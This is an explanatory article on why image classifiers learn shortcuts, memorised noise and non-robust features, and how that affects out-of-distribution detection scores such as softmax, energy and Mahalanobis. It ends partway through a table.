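# Why discriminative networks learn noise and shortcuts, and what this costs when they are used to detect novel inputs

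## What a classifier is trained to do, and how it is used to detect novel inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Because the list of labels is fixed, a cat-dog classifier given a photograph of an airplane still returns "cat" or "dog", possibly with a high probability.

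Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the label. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives medical screening and self-driving cars as examples, where a system that flags an unfamiliar input can fall back on a cautious policy or hand the decision to a person. A popular family of methods needs no second model. These methods compute a number from the existing classifier's internal values and treat the input as novel if the number is too high. How well this works depends on what the classifier learned from a different task, telling the given classes apart.

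### What the training rewards

A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, often several hundred or more. These numbers are the network's features, its internal measurements of properties of the picture. (The word "feature" can also mean the property itself, such as a pointed ear.) A linear layer then gives each class $c$ a score, called a logit:

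$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

The weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$ belong to that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss on an example is 0.69 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, 0.05 when the probability is 0.95, and 0 when it is 1.

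With only two classes the softmax simplifies to

$$p(\text{cat} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_\text{cat} - z_\text{dog})}}$$

so the loss depends only on the gap between the two logits. Logits of 5 and 2 give "cat" a probability of 0.95, and so do logits of 105 and 102. Suppose the extractor measures ear shape, which differs between the cats and the dogs in the training set, and fur, which both have. If fur adds 4 to both logits, the gap stays the same and so does the loss. Measuring fur gains the network nothing, unless fur happens to help in measuring something else. An airplane has no fur, but nothing in the loss depends on registering that, and if the tail fin produces the same reading as a pointed ear, the classifier returns "cat" with high probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the same cat-dog-airplane case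 as part of a much broader attack on detectors built from classifiers.

### Modelling the label and modelling the input

A network of this kind is discriminative: it models $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input. The alternative is to model the inputs themselves. A generative model estimates $p(x \mid y)$, how probable this picture is among pictures of cats, say, and Bayes' rule turns the estimates into a classifier:

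$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')$$

The denominator $p(x)$ is the overall probability of the picture. It looks like the quantity a novelty detector needs, but $p(y \mid x)$ leaves it out. In an invented example, cats and dogs are equally common, and an ordinary cat photograph has a probability of $10^{-3}$ among cats and $10^{-6}$ among dogs. The airplane has probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-12}$. The ratio is a thousand to one for both pictures, so $p(\text{cat} \mid x)$ is 0.999 for both, while $p(x)$ differs by a factor of a million. Even a flawless discriminative network would return the same answer for the two pictures.

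Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a generative objective makes a model account for the whole input, so training cannot stop at the few features that separate the classes. This may not improve novelty detection, however. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, cite earlier evidence that estimates of $p(x)$ from deep generative models were unreliable for detecting novel inputs.

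### Core, shortcut and noise features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a variety of failures under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location. Shape would have fitted the training pictures just as well, and nothing in those pictures indicates which rule the researchers intended.

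This also happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and made reasonably good predictions by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

Three kinds of feature matter for what follows:

- A core feature makes the label correct, such as the shape of the bird in a picture labelled with its species.
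- A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere, such as the background behind the bird. Many papers call it "spurious".
- A noise feature is detail unrelated to the label. A network can use it only to memorise individual training examples.

They come apart when one tests a rule built on each of them:

| Rule built on | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | Pictures from changed conditions |
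|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | works | works | works |
| Shortcut feature | works | works | can fail |
| Noise feature | works | fails | fails |

A single network can learn both a shortcut and noise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, very few of whom were blond men. Their largest networks labelled every training picture correctly, including those of blond men, but misclassified more than 60% of the blond men in new pictures. Whatever the networks learned about the blond men in training did not carry over to others, so the researchers describe it as memorising.

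### Encoded and used

A property can be encoded in $f(x)$, meaning that one can recover it from the features, and still have little effect on the output because the last layer gives it a small weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed how far the two can diverge. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that place waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. In one version every training picture had the matching background. The resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When the researchers swapped the background for plain grey, the same network reached 94%. So the features did contain the bird, and the background had been overriding it. (The network had already trained on ImageNet,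 a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have brought some of its bird features along. The researchers report similar results on other datasets without this head start.)

To test what a network's features encode, researchers usually freeze them and fit a linear classifier to them on data where the shortcut and the label are unrelated. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applied this test to a well-known training method designed to improve performance on the worst-performing group. It found that the method's gains came largely from better weights in the last layer, and that its features were about as good as those from ordinary training.

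### Scores from the logits

A novelty score is a number $s(x)$ that one compares with a threshold, flagging the input as novel if the number is higher. (Many papers reverse the sign, so that high means familiar.) The simplest one comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and uses the maximum softmax probability:

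$$s_\text{MSP}(x) = 1 - \max_c\, p(y=c \mid x)$$

The softmax probability is misleading if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But real digits tended to get even higher confidence, and a detector needs only that difference. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that a model of $p(y \mid x)$ can detect such inputs without a model of $p(x)$. The score is still used, and Li, Lu and colleagues rate it as highly competitive even though they think the whole approach is misconceived.

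Two variants work on the logits directly. One is the maximum logit, $s(x) = -\max_c z_c$. The other is the energy score of Liu and colleagues, here in its simplest form:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Suppose the cat-dog classifier produces these logits:

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog) | 1 − max softmax | −max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6, 1 | 0.007 | −6 | −6.007 |
| Airplane | 2, −3 | 0.007 | −2 | −2.007 |

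The gap is 5 in both rows, so the softmax score cannot separate the pictures, but the other two scores can. Liu and colleagues found a similar real pair with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The softmax confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The maximum logit also helps when many classes are similar. The softmax splits its probability among them, so even a familiar image gets low confidence. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but a large difference on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene.

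It is less clear why the overall level of the logits should indicate novelty. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so the loss by itself does not determine that level. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of the training inputs. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, observed that familiar pictures tend to produce feature vectors of larger magnitude, which would raise their top logits. This seems to be a common pattern in trained networks rather than a guaranteed one.

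Researchers continue to propose new scores in this family. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures the average gap between the largest logit and the rest. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, because some classes get high logits whatever the input.

### Distances between features

The second family stops before the last layer and asks how far $f(x)$ lies from the features of the training examples. The standard version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around those means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest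 class:

$$s_\text{Maha}(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little around their class mean. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and the cat and dog means are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), an input at (2, 0) scores $2^2/4 = 1$. An input at (0, 2) is the same Euclidean distance from the cat mean but scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

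Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on pictures of house numbers, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. They detected 32% of the house numbers with the softmax score and 55% with the Mahalanobis score. Adding distances from earlier layers raised the detection rate to 91%. Earlier layers hold more detail about the particular input, and much of the information that distinguished the house numbers was apparently weak or missing in the last layer.

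### Counting the errors

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are familiar, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore report two other measures, illustrated below with a small example.

Suppose 18 of 20 familiar pictures have novelty scores of 0.3 or less, and the other two score 0.4 and 0.8. Four novel pictures score 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

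AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Here, 4 novel pictures and 20 familiar ones make 4 × 20 = 80 pairs. The novel pictures score higher than 18, 19, 19 and 20 of the familiar ones, which makes 76 pairs, so the AUROC is 76/80 = 0.95.

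FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A threshold of 0.4 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar pictures. It also accepts one of the four novel pictures, the one at 0.35, so the FPR@95 is 25%.

The detector missed a quarter of the novel pictures despite its high AUROC of 0.95. AUROC and FPR@95 can also change by very different amounts. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with an energy score on CIFAR-10, the average FPR@95 fell from 51% to 33%, while the average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%.

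### New classes, and familiar classes in new conditions

"Out-of-distribution" covers two situations that call for different responses. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class. If the cat-dog classifier is shown an airplane, for example, no label it can give is correct. In covariate shift, the input belongs to a familiar class but the conditions have changed. A cat photographed at night, or a drawing of a cat, should still be labeled "cat". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, treats new classes as the main concern of detection because the model should make no prediction on them. In the strict sense, a novel input is one that belongs to none of the training classes.

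A benchmark that mixes new classes with changed conditions can overstate how well a detector finds new classes. If the images of new classes come from another photo collection, the detector's score may change because of the lighting or framing rather than the new object. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, separated the two kinds of change and found that recent detectors are more sensitive to changed conditions than to new classes.

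### What a score can react to

All of these scores are computed from the features or the logits, so two pictures with the same features get the same scores, however different they look to a person. The logits preserve even less, since they don't change when $f(x)$ changes in a way that leaves every $w_c^\top f(x)$ the same. A novelty score can therefore respond only to differences that the features preserve, and training favors features that separate the given classes, whether they reflect the animal, the lawn behind it or an accidental detail of one photograph.

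## Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can fit an entire training set using the accidental details of individual photographs. They gave each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so one frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "cat". Because the content of a picture no longer predicted its label, a network could get the training labels right only by memorising which picture had which label.

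All four networks they tried managed this almost perfectly. The figures below are accuracies in percent, and guessing would give 10%.

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: new pictures | Random labels: training | Random labels: new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
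| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, the usual design for images, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The researchers kept the training settings they had used for the true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, assigning more than a million pictures random labels from 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network got 95.2% of the training labels right, but only 0.11% of the labels of new pictures, close to the 0.1% expected by chance.

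Next they scrambled the pixels of every picture in a different random order, and in another version they drew all the pixels from a Gaussian distribution. The small Inception network still reached zero training error in both cases. It even started to make progress sooner than it had with random labels on real photographs, perhaps because two random images differ more from each other than two photographs of frogs do, and so are easier to tell apart.

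### How few weights memorising takes

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and $2n + d$ weights can produce any outputs whatever on $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction is simple. Choose a direction $a$ that sends every picture $z_i$ to a different point $x_i = a^\top z_i$ on a line, and number the pictures from left to right. Then place a hinge $b_j$ just to the left of each point:

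$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a^\top z - b_j,\, 0)$$

The leftmost picture lies to the right of the first hinge only, so $w_1$ alone sets its output. The second picture lies to the right of two hinges, so $w_2$ can correct its output without changing the first picture's. Setting the remaining weights in order along the line gives every picture the desired output. The direction takes $d$ weights, the hinges take $n$, and the $w_j$ take another $n$.

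For CIFAR-10, which the researchers cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights. Their small Inception network had 1.65 million. The proof only shows that a suitable setting of the weights exists, and it took the experiments to show that ordinary training finds one. (A linear classifier can also fit any labels once it has at least as many independent features as training examples.)

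### What follows from fitting noise

Networks trained on pictures with random labels had a training error close to zero, and all their error appeared on new pictures. This result counts against a natural explanation from statistical learning theory, that large networks work on new data because training may only be able to reach fairly simple rules, despite the many weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the argument that networks limited to simple rules should have failed on the random training labels.

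The experiment does not show that networks memorise when there is something better to learn. Random labels left no alternative. With the true labels, the small Inception network classified 86% of new pictures correctly, which it could not have done from the accidental details of the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a share of the labels. The networks fitted all the training labels at every level of corruption, while the error on new pictures rose steadily with the share, so they were still using what remained of the real pattern. (Some patterns that look like noise to people do predict the label, and they are a different matter.)

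### Regular patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replied by comparing how networks learn real data and noise. If a network only stored its training set, every example should be about equally hard to learn. They trained 100 networks from different starting points for one pass through the training data (one epoch) and counted how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the networks were nearly always right or nearly always wrong about many of the examples. When the inputs were random noise, error rates varied between examples about as much as they would if all examples were equally hard. The variation for real handwritten digits with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the networks were using some shared patterns even when the labels were random.

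A second test measured how much a slight change to one training example would alter the network's loss later in training. The loss was sensitive to only some of the examples when they were 1,000 small images of handwritten digits, but to virtually all of them when they were random inputs, as expected if the network has to learn each random input separately.

The best evidence that networks learn general patterns before they memorise random labels comes from training them on a mix of correct and random labels. Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples and tracked accuracy on held-out examples with correct labels. This accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as fitting the random labels damaged what it had learned.

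They also tracked the share of held-out pictures whose predicted class would flip if the pixels changed by no more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A high share means that many pictures lie close to a boundary between classes, so the boundaries are intricate. The share grew during training and rose sharply as the network went from fitting the real pattern to fitting the noise.

Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, could make random labels harder to fit with little loss of accuracy on real data. It seems to slow memorising but not prevent it, since one of the ImageNet networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted 91% of its random labels with dropout.

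The result describes a tendency in small networks trained on small datasets, but it gives a plausible picture of ordinary training. The network learns what most cats have in common early, and the unusual cats later, perhaps one at a time. The blond men whom the networks of Sagawa and colleagues memorised would be learned in the same way as the unusual cats. Such memorising is not always a fault. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites earlier work according to which high accuracy on new data requires some of it.

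### What random labels teach about the images

A network trained on random labels still learns something about photographs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then on 25,000 other pictures. In many settings it learned the second set faster than a newly initialised network did, whether the new labels were real or random. The weights were scaled back to their original size before the second round of training, so larger weights could not explain the faster learning.

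Maennel and colleagues' explanation concerns the first layer, whose filters each process small patches of the image. Patches vary more in some directions than in others, and these directions (the principal components) are the eigenvectors of the patches' covariance matrix. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs centred on zero, training on random labels produces first-layer weights whose covariance matrix has the same eigenvectors as that of the inputs. The proof uses symmetry. Random labels favour no direction, so any preferred directions in the trained weights must come from the inputs. In experiments, the eigenvectors also matched approximately for real photographs, with both random and real labels.

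To check that this explains the faster learning, they skipped the random-label training and built the filters of three layers directly from the statistics of the pictures. After 100 training steps on real labels, a network with these filters classified 40% of new pictures correctly, compared with 31% for one with ordinary random filters. The gain matched that from copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels.

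With a different scale for the starting weights and a different number of random classes, training on the first set could slow learning of the second instead of speeding it up. Many units in the network's later layers had also stopped responding to most pictures. Maennel and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers specialise in the particular training examples. However, *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* reports no consensus on where memorising takes place, with some studies locating it in the last layers and others in units scattered through the whole network.

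This result is mildly encouraging for novelty detection. A network's features can encode properties of the inputs that are unrelated to the labels, and a novelty score computed from the early layers might make use of them. Maennel and colleagues did not test this.

### Detection can get worse while the classifier improves

If networks learn the exceptions last, they may detect novel inputs better before training ends. *Unleashing Mask* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured the energy score's FPR@95 throughout training on CIFAR-10. Detection was best around epoch 60 and then got worse, although accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures was still improving. After epoch 60 the network became more confident about both familiar and novel pictures, and their scores overlapped more. A similar peak appeared with other network designs, training schedules and sets of novel pictures.

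The researchers attribute the decline to atypical training pictures. The pictures that the network misclassified at epoch 60 but learned later tended to look unusual for their class. After tuning the network on typical and atypical pictures separately, the researchers concluded that continued training on the atypical ones may impair detection.

They then tried to make a finished network forget. They removed some of its weights at random, which made it misclassify mainly atypical pictures, and recorded the resulting average training loss $\hat\ell$. Then they trained the complete network to minimise

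$$|\ell - \hat\ell| + \hat\ell$$

where $\ell$ is its current training loss. On ImageNet, for instance, $\hat\ell$ was about 0.6. A finished network has a loss well below that, so this objective pushes the loss up until it reaches the target. The results with the energy score, in percent, were:

| Training data and network | FPR@95, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
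|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 42.7 → 33.3 | 92.1 → 93.7 | 94.0 → 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 58.5 → 40.4 | 87.7 → 91.7 | 93.9 → 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5 → 74.1 | 76.3 → 76.2 | 74.9 → 64.6 |

On CIFAR-10, detection improved a good deal for about one point of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method cost ten points of accuracy and left the AUROC where it was. (A variant that leaves the original weights alone kept the accuracy and lowered the FPR@95 to 72.2%, but the AUROC fell slightly.)

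The improvement also depended on the kind of novel picture. Forgetting lowered the CIFAR-10 network's FPR@95 from 57% to 42% on pictures of textures, but left it at 55% on CIFAR-100, which contains other classes in the same photographic style and is arguably the harder and more relevant case.

The forgetting experiment tests the explanation only indirectly. The method raises the average loss without identifying the atypical pictures, and relies on the network forgetting them first. A higher loss could also help by making the network less confident in general. The tuning experiment tests more directly whether atypical pictures cause the problem.

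Stopping early is not an easy substitute. When Zhu and colleagues stopped training at the point of best accuracy, the DenseNet's FPR@95 fell only slightly in that comparison, from 38.3% to 37.8%, and the Wide ResNet's rose from 58.5% to 67.6%. Finding the point of best detection evidently requires some other method, and the researchers used novel pictures, the house numbers, to tune theirs.

This is compatible with the common observation that more accurate classifiers make better detectors. That observation comes from comparing different networks, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared stages in the training of one network.

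### Training sets with wrong labels

Real training sets contain mislabelled pictures, which a network can fit only by memorising them or by learning the annotators' mistakes. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested how label errors affect novelty detection, using 20 detectors on 396 classifiers. The classifiers covered three network designs and 22 sets of labels, some clean and others with 9% to 40% of the labels wrong. In some sets, the wrong labels were human errors or came from shopping websites. For each of these sets, the researchers made two artificial versions with the same share of errors, one with the errors spread evenly and one that reproduced which classes people confuse.

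When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all detectors and networks dropped by more than five points. The next table gives the AUROC, in percent, of four detectors, each with the network that suited it best.

| Score | Clean labels | 9% human errors | 40% human errors | 40% evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 77.4 |
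| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 |

GRAM compares the correlations between features at several depths of the network with their range in the training data. Evenly spread label errors usually harmed detection the most, although the Mahalanobis score was an exception. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when people's errors cluster in particular classes or kinds of picture, a network can learn to be unsure about those. Evenly spread errors instead make it less confident about all familiar pictures, which brings their scores closer to those of novel ones.

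Much of the loss comes from familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The researchers compared the novel pictures with two groups of familiar test pictures, those classified correctly and those misclassified. For the softmax score, the median AUROC between misclassified familiar pictures and novel ones was about 50%, no better than chance. Only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 60%, and the rest stayed at or below 55%.

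This explains why detection tends to follow accuracy. AUROC counts pairs of familiar and novel pictures, so if $q$ is the classifier's accuracy,

$$\text{AUROC} = q\,A_\text{right} + (1-q)\,A_\text{wrong}$$

where $A_\text{right}$ and $A_\text{wrong}$ are the values for the two groups. Suppose they are 0.95 and 0.5. At an accuracy of 95% the overall AUROC is 0.93, and at 60% it is 0.77, although the detector is exactly as good on each group as before. A fall in AUROC after training on wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that memorising has spoiled the features. The classifier may simply be making more mistakes that the score cannot tell from novelty.

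Whether that confusion matters depends on what happens to a flagged picture. Flagging a misclassified cat is useful if a person then looks at the picture, but harmful if the system discards it or treats it as an example of a new class.

The four detectors that did best on misclassified pictures were GRAM, two versions of the Mahalanobis score, and a method that combines the energy with the features' distance from the main directions of the training data. All four use the features rather than the logits alone. GRAM and one of the Mahalanobis versions also use several layers, and their AUROC fell least as accuracy declined. However, these two detectors worked best with a ResNet, a convolutional network, and often did worse than chance with the other two network designs.

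Stopping training at the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation pictures helped almost all the detectors, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' Wide ResNet comparison. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet did not remove the problem. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained such networks on half the classes in collections of birds and aircraft, and used the other half as novel inputs. Detection got worse as they raised the share of wrong labels from zero to 10% and then 20%, and all 20 detectors remained poor at separating misclassified familiar birds and aircraft from new kinds.

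## Predictive patterns that look like noise to people

Some patterns look meaningless to a person but still predict the label in new pictures from the same source. They are therefore not noise features in the sense used so far, unlike the details that networks memorise when the labels are random, which are useless on new pictures. A network that relies on these predictive patterns can be highly confident about a picture in which a person recognises nothing.

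The main experiments on such patterns date from 2014 to 2020 and used networks that are now old. The results show what trained classifiers can do, but not how often current ones do it.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations work because they change patterns that help to classify pictures correctly. Many researchers had seen the errors as aberrations.

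Their definitions use two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ with an average of zero. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is useful but non-robust if small alterations $\delta$, chosen to do the most damage, can reverse that correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] < 0$$

In an invented example, a faint checkerboard pattern raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pictures of cats have the pattern and pictures of dogs have its negative. Each value also varies at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which hides the pattern from a person. A classifier that adds up the evidence from all the values gets 99.7% of the pictures right. But changing each value by 0.009, which is just as hard to see,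 reverses the pattern and cuts the accuracy to about 1%.

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class. In one version they drew it at random. In another they took the next class in the list, so that every cat got the target "deer".
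3. They altered the picture in 100 small steps to make the network classify it as the target. The total change could not exceed a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 2 per value on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
4. They replaced the picture's label with the target.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. The researchers did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows the percentage accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

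| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most striking because the visible content of the training images was misleading. Every picture of a cat carried the label "deer", so a network that had learned only what cats look like would call every ordinary cat a deer and score zero. The network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned patterns from the faint alterations that also occur in real photographs.

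In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated picture, adjusted it until a trained network's last-layer features matched those of a given training picture, and gave it that picture's label. When they matched the features of an ordinary network, a new network trained on the resulting pictures reached 87.7% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures but had almost no resistance to adversarial alterations. When they matched the features of a network trained to withstand such alterations, the new network reached 85.4% on normal test pictures. It also kept 48% accuracy under adversarial alterations of up to 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures. Removing the fragile patterns from the data made ordinary training produce a more resistant classifier.

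### Whether the patterns are really features

Several researchers questioned the mislabelled-picture experiment in a published discussion. *Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment by Gabriel Goh, showed that the alterations can add traces of the target class's visible, robust features, which would help a network trained with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but pointed to the version that used the next class as the target. Visible features in that version mostly point to the wrong answer, so this leakage is unlikely to explain its result.

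Another objection was that the new network might be copying the old one. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues noted that the experiment also works when the new network has a different design, so it cannot be recovering the old network's weights. It could still be recovering the old network's features, which is what they had hypothesised. Their reply seems right, because the new network was never trained on a correctly labelled cat and could recognise ordinary cats only if they shared something with the alterations that pointed to "cat".

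Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, limited the claim in a different way. He constructed alterations that fool one network but not others, and a network trained on the altered pictures did not learn to classify ordinary ones. So some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed otherwise, and they used his result against the copying objection, since here too many pictures were labelled in line with the old network's answers, but there was nothing general to learn from them. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the initial sceptics in this discussion later replicated and extended the findings.

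In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later challenged what "useful" should mean. They rebuilt the feature-matched pictures and trained networks on them by ordinary training with labels and by three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and a diffusion model, which removes added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original pictures.

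On CIFAR-10, the robust pictures kept at least 79% of the original accuracy with every training method. The non-robust pictures worked well with ordinary training, but kept only 43% with contrastive learning and 31% with the worst-performing method. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

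Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training, comparable to a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to all pictures of one class. This conclusion depends on their definition, under which a pattern is truly useful only if every method can learn from it. Their results don't contradict the original finding that the patterns predict labels and that a network trained only to predict labels will learn them. A novelty score computed from that network will be affected by the patterns whether or not they meet the definition.

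Recent studies have extended the debate but not settled it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that predictive patterns that look like noise to people are also common in medical pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which robustly trained networks do better than ordinary ones, which shows that these patterns can do harm without an attacker. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on Nakkiran's point by separating adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs" that do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. This would put the weakness in the network rather than in the pictures.

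### Confidence from a few pixels

Ilyas and colleagues had to alter pictures to isolate these patterns. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, only removed things. They looked for a small set of pixels $S$ that keeps the network's confidence in its answer $c$ above a threshold when an average value replaces all the other pixels:

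$$p(y=c \mid x_S) \ge \tau$$

They found these pixels by starting with the complete image and masking one pixel at a time. At each step, they tested every remaining pixel and masked the one whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. The pixels masked last are those that best support the network's answer. Testing every pixel would take too long on ImageNet, so there they ranked the pixels by the gradient of the confidence and masked many at a time.

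For CIFAR-10 pictures that a network had classified with at least 99% confidence, the network needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, about 50 of 1,024, to stay that confident. For ImageNet, an Inception network needed 9% of the pixels on average to stay at 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders of the picture, away from the object. In a picture of a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and in pictures of traffic lights they lay in the sky.

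Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels. They got 19% right, compared with roughly 94% for people shown complete pictures. The networks hardly noticed the difference, as the following accuracies show, in percent:

| Network | Trained and tested on full pictures | Trained on full pictures, tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
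|---|---|---|---|---|
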